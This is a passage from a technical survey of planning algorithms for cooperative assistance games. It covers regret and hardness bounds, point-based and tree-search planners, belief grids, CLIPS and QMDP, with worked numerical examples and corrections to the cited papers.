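Some models of error avoid this problem. If the human usually picks her best action but chooses at random with a fixed probability, her average is a weighted mix of the maximum and the plain mean. Neither can fall when an option improves, so pruning is safe. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) proposes an average called mellowmax that also never falls when one of its inputs rises. With its parameter set to 5, it gives 0.863 for the values (1, 0) and 0.877 for (1, 0.5). Asadi and Littman also construct action probabilities that produce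 this average, using a Boltzmann rule in which β varies with the situation. If the human followed this rule, a planner could safely discard any plan that another plan matches or beats in every state. However, they designed the rule for learning algorithms and do not test it as a description of people.

The Boltzmann average also causes difficulty in games with no last round, where value iteration repeats the update until the values converge. Convergence is guaranteed if each update shrinks the difference between any two sets of values. Taking the maximum with a discount factor below 1 ensures this, but the Boltzmann average can enlarge differences. At β = 5 and values (1, 0.5), raising the first value by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 raises the average by about 0.012. Asadi and Littman give an ordinary MDP with two states and a discount factor of 0.98 in which the update has two fixed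 points for a range of β around 16.55. Games with a fixed number of rounds avoid this problem because their values are computed one round at a time, backward from the last.

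## The best guarantee an efficient algorithm can give

The exponential factor that remains after the generalized Bellman update is present even in the one-round game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study. They prove a guarantee on how close an efficient algorithm can come to the joint optimum, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can have a better guarantee.

### One exchange per round

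In each round, the human sees her goal θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, then takes its own action. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the two actions and the goal. Nothing carries over to the next round. The sequence of goals can be anything, but it is fixed before play starts.

A human policy assigns an action to each goal, and an assistant policy assigns a reply to each human action. Suppose a person wants one of three dishes and can press one of two buttons, and the assistant then serves a dish. Her policy maps each dish she might want to a button, and the assistant's policy maps each button to the dish it serves.

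The assistants in the previous sections learned only from the human's actions. Here, the assistant also sees the reward it earned after each round, but not what its other replies would have earned. The human knows her goal and the reward function, so she can work out what every pair of actions would have earned.

Success is measured against the best fixed pair of policies for the goals that actually came up. A fixed pair earns the same reward each time a goal recurs, so only the frequencies of the goals matter. If each dish comes up in a third of the T rounds, the benchmark is T times the joint optimum for a prior of one third each. The α-approximate assistance regret is the amount by which the players fall short of a fraction α of this benchmark:

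$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta_t).$$

If this regret grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the average reward ends up at least α times the benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) with algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of rounds, goals and actions.

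### Too few signals, or too little computation

The game with three dishes and two buttons has two separate sources of loss. The first is the limited number of buttons. An assistant that knew which dish the person wanted would always serve it, but with two buttons it can serve at most two different dishes, and the person wants the remaining one a third of the time. The joint optimum is therefore 2/3, even with unlimited computation. The second source is approximation, since an efficient algorithm is guaranteed only 0.632 of that optimum.

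| Three equally likely dishes, two buttons | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Oracle value | 1 |
| Joint optimum | 0.67 |
| Guaranteed by the 1 − 1/e factor | 0.42 |
| Always serving the same dish | 0.33 |

A third button would raise the joint optimum to 1 and the guarantee to 0.63. Better algorithms can at most close the gap between the guarantee and the joint optimum.

This game is small enough that the assistant doesn't have to settle for 0.42. It has only 3² = 9 policies, and a computer that tries them all will find six that reach 2/3. With 20 human actions and 20 replies, the assistant has about 10²⁶ policies, which is too many to try.

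Loss from computation can also occur when there are enough signals to satisfy every goal. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, two buttons and three dishes. Dish A satisfies goals 1 and 2, dish B satisfies goals 3 and 4, and dish C satisfies goals 1 and 3. Serving A for one button and B for the other always works. A greedy algorithm picks one dish at a time, choosing the dish that satisfies the most goals not yet covered. All three dishes tie at the start, and if the algorithm picks C, either remaining dish adds only one goal. The algorithm then satisfies the person's goal with probability 3/4 instead of 1.

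The greedy algorithm can do no worse than this with two picks. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) gives the standard proof that k greedy picks cover at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of what the best k picks cover. This fraction is 0.75 for two picks, 0.704 for three and 0.651 for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows.

### An assistant policy as a set of pairs

The greedy argument works when the human's actions are pure signals. In general, her actions also affect the reward, as preparing bread does in the kitchen. To cover this case, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first have the human respond optimally to the assistant's policy, which removes her policy from the search. The generalized Bellman update does the same.

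They then write an assistant policy as a set S of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the reply to it. The value of the set for a given goal is that of its best pair:

$$V_\theta(S) = \max\big\{\, r(a^H, a^A; \theta) \;:\; (a^H, a^A) \in S \,\big\}.$$

This function is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. Adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding the same pair to a subset of that set. For a person who wants soup, adding the pair (button 2, soup) gains 1 if no button yet produces soup, but nothing if button 1 already does.

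A set of pairs can be a policy only if it contains at most one reply to each human action. A constraint that sorts elements into groups and limits how many may come from each group is called a partition matroid. Here the pairs are grouped by human action, and the limit is one per group.

The limit makes greedy choices riskier. Suppose (button 1, X) and (button 2, Y) each satisfy goal 1, while only (button 1, Z) satisfies goal 2. A greedy algorithm may start with (button 1, X). It can then no longer cover goal 2, because button 1 is taken, so it covers one goal instead of two.

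Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead use a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023). The method replaces the choice of one reply per button with weights that add up to 1, such as one third on each dish. If rewards are 0 or 1, the relaxed value for a goal is the total weight on pairs that satisfy it, capped at 1. For rewards in between, the value is a weighted sum of such capped totals, one for each reward level. These functions are concave, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a local peak below the highest one, and standard methods can learn good weights even when the goals arrive one at a time. In each round, a random draw turns the weights into a policy.

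The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from this last step. Suppose there are k buttons, and button j has weight $x_j$ on replies that satisfy the goal. If the algorithm draws a reply for each button independently, the chance that no button produces a satisfying reply is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - x_j) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j x_j\Big)^k.$$

When the weights $x_j$ add up to 1, the relaxed value is 1, and the drawn policy satisfies the goal with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. This is the same expression as in the greedy bound, and it is never less than 1 − 1/e. When the weights add up to less than 1, the drawn policy achieves at least the same fraction of the relaxed value.

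Suppose there are three dishes and two buttons, and each button gives each dish a weight of one third. The relaxed value is then 2/3 for each dish. If each button's dish is drawn independently, a given dish is available with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56, well above the guaranteed 0.42.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' pseudocode for this step needs a correction. It writes the weights as a mixture of complete policies and then picks one of those policies at random. Equal weights on three dishes, for example, can be written as an equal mixture of "always dish 1", "always dish 2" and "always dish 3". Picking one of these at random earns only 1/3, which is half the relaxed value and less than the theorem requires. Drawing the reply for each button independently fixes the step, and the theorem still holds.

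When the prior is known, the relaxation's maximum also gives an upper bound on the joint optimum of the particular game. In the three-dish game that bound is 2/3. Even if the joint optimum has not been found, the policy mixture worth 5/9 is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 83 per cent of it, compared with 63 per cent under the general guarantee.

### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

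So far a single planner has chosen both policies. In the repeated game, the human and the assistant learn separately. The assistant never sees the goals, so it cannot run the planner's algorithm, but the human can. In the scheme of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human runs the algorithm on the goals of past rounds, obtains a pair of policies, and follows the one meant for the human. The assistant has to discover the other policy by trial and error.

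It does so with a separate learning algorithm for each human action. When the person presses button 1, the algorithm for button 1 chooses the dish and learns from the reward, while the algorithm for button 2 stays as it was. The difficulty is that the meaning of a button changes whenever the human changes her policy, and the assistant then has to learn it again. Lemma 4.4 splits the regret accordingly:

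$$R_T^{\alpha} \;\le\; R^{\alpha}_{\text{planner}} + R^{\text{track}}_{\text{assistant}}(S) + \delta T.$$

The first term is the regret the planner would have if it controlled both players. The second is the assistant's tracking regret, its shortfall against a sequence of policies that can change up to S times. S limits how often the planner switches policies, and δ is the probability that it exceeds this limit. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the human rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

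To keep the human stable, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an optimizer that usually leaves its weights unchanged from one round to the next. They also reuse the same random numbers for every draw, so the policy changes only when the weights do. The number of switches then grows roughly as √T. The assistant's tracking regret grows as the square root of T times the number of switches, which gives

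$$\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}.$$

The regret falls to about √T if the players agree on a code before the game. When the human changes her policy, she plays a prearranged random string of actions to announce the change, then spells out the assistant's new policy in further actions. If each player has four actions, the assistant has 4⁴ = 256 possible policies, and four human actions are enough to name one. In a game of a million rounds, the announcement string is 20 actions long, which makes it very unlikely to appear by accident. Each change of policy therefore takes 24 rounds, during which her actions do not serve her goal.

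No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the human has only one action, and so can't signal anything, the assistant has to learn which of two goals is slightly more common, and the mistakes it makes while learning this add up to about √T.

It is hard to tell from these rates how soon the guarantee becomes useful. With four actions each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the T^(3/4) bound puts the average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 655 million rounds, compared with about 100,000 for the bound with a shared code. The omitted factors would raise both figures, but the bounds cover the worst case, and learning may be much faster in practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments testing this. They suspect that the dependence on the number of actions could be improved.

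### Why no efficient algorithm can do better

The hardness result rests on maximum k-coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a given collection so that their union contains as many elements as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a goal, each set is a reply the assistant can give, and the human has k actions that serve only as signals. The players receive a reward of 1 if the assistant's set contains the human's goal. An assistant policy therefore uses at most k sets, and if all goals are equally likely, its best expected reward is the fraction of elements those sets cover.

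Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e plus a small margin. A learning algorithm that guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum could tell them apart. Suppose it guaranteed 0.7. One would run it on randomly drawn goals until its average regret was below 0.017, then calculate the exact expected reward of every policy pair it had used. If some k sets cover everything, the average of these rewards is at least 0.683 in expectation, so there is a fair chance that some pair exceeds 0.675. If no k sets do, then with a suitably chosen margin no pair exceeds 0.666.

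This test never returns yes when the correct answer is no, and when the correct answer is yes, it returns yes with at least some constant probability. RP is the class of problems that have such a test running in polynomial time. Theorem 4.3 therefore implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which few researchers believe. More precisely, the regret of any such algorithm would either grow almost as fast as T or fail to be polynomial in the size of the game.

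The last step of the proof comes from *Online submodular welfare maximization* (2012), by Kapralov, Post and Vondrák. They study items that arrive one at a time and must each be assigned to one of several agents on arrival. An efficient algorithm that knows all the items in advance can guarantee a factor of 1 − 1/e, but one that must assign each item as it arrives can guarantee only 1/2, again unless RP = NP. In the repeated assistance game, learning during play does not lower the factor, because the players can revise their policies in every round.

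The problem is hard because both policies must be chosen together. In a one-round game, a best response to a known human policy is easy to compute. The assistant updates its belief after each possible human action, compares the expected rewards of its replies, and picks the best, which takes roughly N × $M_H$ × $M_A$ operations. The joint optimum is hard to compute only when the number of human actions grows with the game. If that number is small and fixed, a computer can try every assistant policy in polynomial time.

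The limit is a worst-case result and does not imply that typical games lose 37 per cent. It also applies to longer games, because they include one-round games as a special case. A planner that samples beliefs or futures therefore faces the same limit if it must run in polynomial time on every game.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the human to run her half of the algorithm. She must keep a weight for every pair of actions, update the weights from past goals, and follow the resulting policy whatever the assistant does. Hardly any user would behave this way. The assistant's half is less demanding, since the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. If the human kept to one policy and did not react to the assistant, then by the tracking bound the assistant's average reward would approach that of the best response to her policy, without the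 factor of 0.632. But if she signals badly, even the best response may earn far less than the joint optimum.

The goals must also not depend on what the players do. In the game with three goals and two signals, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an opponent who sees the history and picks each new goal can hold the players to an average of 1/2, while the best fixed pair in hindsight earns at least 2/3. Because the players randomize separately, every round has some goal that they get right at most half the time, and the opponent picks that one. Their exact regret is then at least T/6. An average of 1/2 still exceeds the 0.42 that the approximate guarantee requires in this game. In the version with five goals and four signals, the benchmark is at least 4/5, and 0.632 of that is 0.506, which is above 1/2, so the approximate guarantee fails too. Something similar could happen with a person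 whose wishes change in response to what the assistant has learned to do.

Seeing the reward is also a strong assumption, because in practice the user might have to rate every reply. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) do without it in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*. Their helper sees only the other agent's actions, not the cost both are trying to reduce. They prove that repeated play converges to optimal policies if the cost's slope changes gradually and flattens out only at the minimum. The coverage games behind the hardness result have no such slope, since their replies are separate sets and their rewards jump between 0 and 1. Isa and colleagues also tested their method with people operating a machine and with a reinforcement learning agent balancing a pole on a cart.

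The largest restriction is that each round is a single exchange, after which the human's goal can change. The assistant can therefore learn how to read the human's actions, but it cannot narrow down a lasting goal. In the kitchen, one goal persists over several moves, so an early action both prepares food and informs the assistant's later choices. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave two problems open: long interactions under one preference, and games in which the assistant also has private information.

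## Planning with sampled beliefs and sampled futures

When one goal lasts for a whole task, a planner has to look several rounds ahead. Exact value iteration prepares plans for every belief the assistant could hold, most of which never occur during the game. Two families of approximate planners reduce computation by sampling. Point-based planners search for the best plan only at a finite set of beliefs, and tree-search planners simulate ways the game might continue from the current situation. Malik and colleagues adapted one algorithm from each family to assistance games.

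### One vector for each stored belief

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) in 2003. Like exact value iteration, it works backwards from the last round, but it stores a list B of beliefs and, for each one, keeps only the α-vector of the plan that is best there. With 50 stored beliefs, it never carries more than 50 vectors from one round to the next.

Discarding plans that are not the best at any belief in B can cause errors at other beliefs. Suppose the assistant has three plans left, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The third is a cautious plan that does fairly well for either dish. If B contains only the two beliefs at which the assistant is certain of the dish, PBVI discards the cautious plan, because another plan is better at each of those beliefs. At even odds, the remaining plans are each worth 0.5, while the cautious plan is worth 0.7.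 PBVI keeps the cautious plan if B also includes the even-odds belief.

PBVI therefore extends its list as it runs. In the adapted version, the planner takes each stored belief and simulates one round for each assistant action. It draws a state, samples the human's action and computes the resulting belief. It then adds the new belief farthest from those already stored and repeats the backward pass with the longer list. It stops when the plan for the starting belief reaches a target value. Since every added belief comes from simulated play, the planner spends little effort on beliefs that cannot occur.

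### The error bound

The quality of the result depends on how closely the stored beliefs cover the rest. Let $\epsilon_B$ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Theorem 3 of Malik and colleagues bounds the error η in the value function, for any number of rounds, by

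$$\eta \le \frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the values of two plans in the same state can differ by at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. The other appears because errors from successive rounds add up.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and $\epsilon_B$ = 0.1, it equals 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the bound does not rule out an assistant with zero return. Reducing the bound to 1 would require $\epsilon_B$ = 0.0025. Covering all beliefs that closely takes 400 stored beliefs per visible state with two goals and, by a comparison of volumes, at least 1.3 trillion with six.

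The error bound is tighter in small games. In the two-round kitchen the pair can earn at most 1 in total, so the same argument limits the error to 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195. Also, $\epsilon_B$ is defined over reachable beliefs only, and with six recipes and a rational human, at most 63 beliefs are reachable from a given state and prior. A planner that stored all of them for every reachable visible state would have $\epsilon_B$ = 0.

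For a Boltzmann-rational human, the theorem fails as stated. Its proof treats each backup as a step in an ordinary POMDP, where the human's behavior is fixed, but her behavior depends on the vectors the planner has kept. An approximate planner and an exact one therefore plan for humans who act differently. The three-dish game from the discussion of pruning is a counterexample. PBVI discards dish 2 there, as exact pruning does, and at β = 5 its plan is worth about 0.015 less than the best plan. A discount factor slightly below 1 hardly changes this loss, and the loss remains even when storing more beliefs reduces the bound to zero.

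### The problem inside each backup

In an ordinary POMDP, a backup at one belief takes little computation. For each action and observation, the planner picks the stored vector with the highest value at the resulting belief. With four observations and 20 stored vectors, this takes 80 comparisons per action. The planner can choose the vector for each observation separately because what the agent does after one observation does not affect how likely the others are.

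In an assistance game it does affect them. Whether the human makes bread depends on how the assistant would reply to bread, and also on how it would reply to meat, to tomatoes and to waiting. An exact backup at belief b must therefore choose all the replies together. For each assistant action $a^R$, it has to find the map v from human actions to stored continuations that maximizes

$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_H\big((x,\theta),\, a^H,\, (a^R, v)\big).$$

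With four human actions and 20 stored vectors, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 such maps. With eight human actions there are about 26 billion.

This is the one-round problem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, with the stored continuations as the assistant's possible replies. Their limit of about 63 per cent on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee therefore applies to a single backup when the number of human actions grows with the game. Neither paper states this conclusion, which follows from combining them. PBVI reduces the number of beliefs at which the planner must solve the one-round problem, but each instance can still be hard.

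The rounding method for one-round games could serve as an approximate backup if rewards are never negative and the human is rational. It would keep at least 63 per cent of the value at each step, but the losses would compound, so the guarantee would fall to about 10 per cent after five steps, even if the stored beliefs caused no further error.

The backup rule that Malik and colleagues print picks the continuation for each human action separately instead of making the joint choice. When it considers a continuation, it predicts her behavior as though that continuation would follow no matter which action she took. In the two-dish game, the rule therefore treats both signals as equally good for her. If she breaks ties at random, the rule values the game at 0.5, whereas the exact update finds a plan worth 1.

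The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from the printed rule. It goes through the stored continuations one at a time, and it computes the human's Q-values from a map v that it never defines. If v assigns the same continuation to all her actions, the plan is the same sequence of moves whatever she does.

The program behind the experiments may have handled this better than the printed versions. A perfect score in the kitchen games would not show whether it did, because some of them do not require the assistant to watch the human. In the two-round game with a sandwich and soup, the assistant can make meat and then bread regardless of what the human does. A rational human who knows this can finish the soup with two units of tomatoes, or the sandwich with one unit of bread.

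### Point-based results in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues ran standard and adapted PBVI for an hour each. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is the value of certain success after two rounds at a discount factor of 0.95 (0.95²). With five ingredients, standard PBVI found only a plan with a value of 0. The adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients.

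In a test with four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.67875 and the standard version 0.45125. The standard version's score is exactly half of 0.9025, which is the result expected from a planner that makes the right dish for two of four equally likely recipes. The adapted version's score is very close to three quarters of 0.9025 (0.676875), so it probably succeeded with three of the four recipes.

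### Simulating the game forward

POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, plans during play. Before each move, it simulates thousands of games from the current situation and then takes the action with the best average result. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree's nodes are histories, each a sequence of past actions and observations. One simulation goes as follows:

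1. Draw a state, including a goal, from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree, choosing an action at each node and simulating the observation that follows.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and play on with random moves.
4. Use the discounted reward to update the average of every action taken in the tree.

A rule called UCB1 makes the choices in the second step. At history h, it selects the action a with the highest value of

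$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where V is the action's average result so far, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose that after 100 visits to a node, one action has an average of 0.5 from 96 tries and another has 0.3 from 4. With c = 1 the scores are 0.72 and 1.37, so the search tries the second action again. If that action keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first.

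POMCP represents beliefs with samples, called particles. Each node stores the states of the simulations that passed through it. If 75 of the 100 states at a node have soup as the goal, the belief at that node gives soup a probability of 0.75. Because the planner never has to list all the states, it works well in large state spaces.

Large action sets are harder to handle because the search has to try each action many times. With four recipes and four ingredients, the coordinator has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 joint actions. With 30,000 simulations, the search can try each one fewer than ten times on average at the first move.

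Malik and colleagues' adaptation searches over only the assistant's five actions. It simulates the human using running estimates, stored at each node, of the value of each of her actions under each goal. When a simulation has drawn soup as the goal, she chooses using the soup estimates and a separate exploration bonus. The first move has 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 combinations of goal, assistant action and human action, so 30,000 simulations provide 300 samples of each if spread evenly.

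The human's exploratory choices also distort the beliefs. They leave particles in the tree just as her deliberate choices do, so she appears noisier than she is in her model. The distortion fades as the number of simulations grows.

### Tree-search results

The comparison included a third planner, FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can see one another's behavior. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, the planners earned:

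| Planner | Average value |
|---|---|
| POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |

The adapted planner has the highest average, but the ranges overlap and its results vary the most. If the right dish can always be made in two rounds, the optimum is 0.9025 and the adapted planner reaches about 70 per cent of it.

With two recipes, the adapted planner did better than the others at every number of ingredients. Standard POMCP did poorly above four ingredients. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted planner solved the game within 30,000 simulations. Malik and colleagues also ran the six-ingredient game for 500,000 simulations, and the adapted planner converged to the true value faster than the other two planners.

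More ingredients make the search harder partly because random play then completes a recipe less often. If both players move at random for two rounds in the three-ingredient kitchen, they make the soup with probability 12/256, or about 5 per cent. With seven ingredients, the probability of making the same soup falls to 12/4,096, or 0.3 per cent. Until a simulation succeeds, every action has an average of 0, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. AssistanceZero addresses this by replacing random play with a neural network's predictions.

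The largest domain that Malik and colleagues report solving had about 10¹⁰ states. Such counts can exaggerate the difficulty for a tree search, which visits only the states that simulated play reaches. In a two-round game with seven ingredients, for example, the pair can produce only 330 different lists of ingredients. The experiments also used few goals.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

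According to Theorem 4, adapted POMCP's values converge to the optimal values if exploration is suitable. After N visits to a history, the bias in its value is of order log N / N. The theorem gives no error bound for 30,000 simulations. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that tree search does not guarantee solutions of similar quality from one run to the next.

The proof also has a gap. In it, the search tries every human action infinitely often, so the estimates of the human's Q-values converge to the true ones, and the rest is an ordinary POMDP. But the true Q-values depend on how the assistant will reply, which the search is still working out from the human's simulated behavior.

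The two sets of estimates can reinforce each other at a poor solution. In the two-dish game with a prior of 0.9 on dish 1, suppose that early in the search the simulated human gives both signals equally often, whichever dish she wants. The assistant then does best by serving dish 1 after either signal, so the human has no reason to start signalling her preference. The assistant occasionally tries dish 2, but too rarely to make one signal clearly better for her than the other. The search can settle on a value of 0.9, although a pair that used the signals to communicate would earn 1. The theorem is correct only if "suitable exploration" excludes such outcomes, and it is doubtful that UCB1 does.

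Exact value iteration avoids this problem because it evaluates every plan, including those in which the assistant responds to signals the human is not yet using.

Even when the search finds a joint optimum, the human has to know which one it found in order to play her part. The two-dish game has two equally good codes, and random variation in the simulations determines which one the search adopts. POMCP computes this during play, so she cannot know it beforehand.

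### A grid of beliefs

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a more direct method, which divides the range of beliefs into a grid and computes values at each grid point. The human in the model is Boltzmann-rational, sees the assistant's action before choosing her own, and can work out what the assistant believes. For each visible state $s$ and belief $b$, the method computes $Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the best expected result if the human takes action $a^H$, the assistant takes action $a^R$, and $\theta$ is the true goal.

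In each backup, the human's choice depends on what the assistant will believe after each of her actions, and that belief depends, by Bayes' rule, on how likely she was to take the action under each goal. The method resolves this circularity by looking for a fixed point, where her choices and the assistant's interpretation of them are consistent. It repeats this for every state and grid point, working back from the last round.

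There can be several fixed points. In the two-dish game at even odds, with β = 5, let q be the probability that the human gives signal 1 when she wants dish 1 and signal 2 when she wants dish 2. If q is above 1/2, the assistant serves dish 1 after signal 1 and dish 2 after signal 2. The matching signal is then worth 1 and the other 0, so q = 0.993. Likewise, q = 0.007 is a fixed point with the code reversed. At q = 1/2 the signals carry no information. If the assistant breaks the tie by always serving dish 1, the human has no reason to prefer either signal, so this is a third fixed point. Each code is worth 0.993, and the uninformative fixed point is worth 0.5.

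Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point may not be unique. In their example, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, but using the blue button for red objects and the red button for blue ones would also be consistent. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will have to account for people's tendency to settle on the obvious pairing.

They solved a grid-based cooking game with two recipes. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted, so there are 18 visible states. In their example, the human wants soup and the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits, the robot infers that she wants soup, because a human who wanted salad would have added spinach on that turn. A robot that expected her to act as if it already knew the recipe would not have inferred the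 right one.

A grid becomes expensive as the number of goals grows. With two goals a belief is a single number, and a spacing of 0.01 gives 101 grid points for each visible state. The same spacing gives 176,851 points for four goals and about 97 million for six. For their games with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues switched to a modified form of POMDP value iteration. These are the success rates they computed, beside those of an assistant and a human who ignores what the assistant is learning:

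| Human | She plans for what the assistant learns | She ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 29% | 24% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Rational | 100% | 71% |

At β = 1 she makes so many mistakes that planning for what the assistant learns brings little benefit.

### Later planners

PBVI and POMCP each started a family of algorithms, and Malik and colleagues suggest that the generalized update would also work in the later members. SARSOP, a 2008 variant of PBVI, mostly stores beliefs that optimal play is likely to reach. In the kitchen example, planners for mixed observability, such as the 2010 method of Ong and colleagues, would need only one probability for each recipe, instead of one for each combination of recipe and ingredient list.

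*DESPOT* (2016) describes a tree search that considers only the histories that occur under a set of sampled scenarios. Each scenario fixes the starting state and all later chance events. With four actions, four observations and five rounds, a complete tree has about a million full-length histories. With 100 scenarios there are at most 102,400, because each scenario produces only one sequence of observations for a given sequence of actions. The search also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. If these bounds are accurate, DESPOT needs fewer simulations than POMCP, according to *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025), which uses both planners.

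In the joint problem, a DESPOT scenario cannot fix the human's actions in advance, because they depend on what the assistant plans to do. The planner would have to estimate the human's Q-values during the search, as adapted POMCP does. Malik and colleagues did not test SARSOP, DESPOT or a mixed-observability planner, and it is unclear whether anyone has since adapted one to the joint problem. These planners need no adaptation to compute a best response to a fixed human policy, because fixing the policy turns the game into an ordinary POMDP. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (2024) applies online POMDP planning to robots that must recognize a person's intentions.

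### Helpers that infer a goal from a short list

Researchers had built assistants based on this simpler problem before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) describes one, a planner for computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative video games. The sidekick plans during play and keeps a belief about what the human player intends. Because it considers how its actions will change that belief, it can act to reveal the player's intention or choose a move that is useful under several possible intentions.

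*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that also learns from what the person says. CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both players, carries out her own part and sometimes describes part of the plan in words. It computes such a joint plan for each possible goal. It then calculates how likely the person's actions would be under that plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely her words would be.

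CLIPS does not use its own actions as evidence of the human's goal. If it did, an assistant that had not yet acted could infer that the human's plan included no actions for it, and therefore that she had a goal she could achieve without help.

The tests used lists of goals short enough for CLIPS to update the probability of every goal exactly: four gems in a puzzle with locked doors, and 6 to 12 tasks in a simulated household. In 30 gem puzzles, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the person's words and 0.31 for one that used only her actions. People who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. With a simulated human, the words-only version's plans were 1.26 times as long as those of CLIPS, and the actions-only version's were 1.68 times as long. In 25 household problems, the average probability of the true goal was 0.63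 for CLIPS, 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that listing every possibility stops working once there are too many goals, plans and commands. They propose sampling the likely ones, much as POMCP does with its particles. CLIPS also saves computation by choosing actions without considering what it might learn later. It weights the cost of reaching each possible goal by that goal's probability. Unlike the sidekick in POMCoP, it therefore can't plan actions to find out what the person wants.

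## Short-horizon rules that assume the goal will soon be known

CLIPS chooses its actions using QMDP, a shortcut that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described in 1995 for POMDPs in general, before assistance games were introduced.

### The QMDP rule

The assistant first solves the game once for each goal, as if it knew that goal. Each of these problems is an ordinary MDP, and its solution gives $Q_\theta(s, a^R)$, the expected return if the assistant takes action $a^R$ in state s and plays optimally for θ from then on. During the game, the assistant averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

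$$Q(s, b, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R).$$

With six recipes, the assistant solves six MDPs and doesn't need to build a conditional plan. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of goals.

The QMDP formula would be exact if the assistant learned the goal immediately after its next action. It usually doesn't, so the formula is optimistic. The value is calculated as if the assistant could use a different policy for each goal, but it has to use one policy for all the goals it cannot yet tell apart. QMDP's predicted value is therefore never below the value of the best response.

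In a small example of the problem, the human wants dish 1 or dish 2 with equal probability and gives no hint unless the assistant asks. Serving either dish ends the game, with a reward of 1 for the right dish and 0 for the wrong one. Asking a question gives a reward of −0.05 and gets a truthful answer. The discount factor is 0.95.

| First action | Value according to QMDP | Value with optimal play afterwards |
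|---|---|---|
| Serve either dish | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.86 |

QMDP chooses to wait because it treats the goal as known from the next round on. But waiting leaves the belief at even odds, so the assistant waits forever and earns 0, which is worse than guessing. Reducing the penalty for asking would not help. Under QMDP's assumption that the goal is about to become known anyway, an answer has no value, so waiting scores higher than asking whenever the penalty is above zero.

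Because the value QMDP predicts is optimistic, subtracting the policy's simulated return from it gives an upper limit on the loss. Here the limit is 0.95, and the true loss is 0.90.

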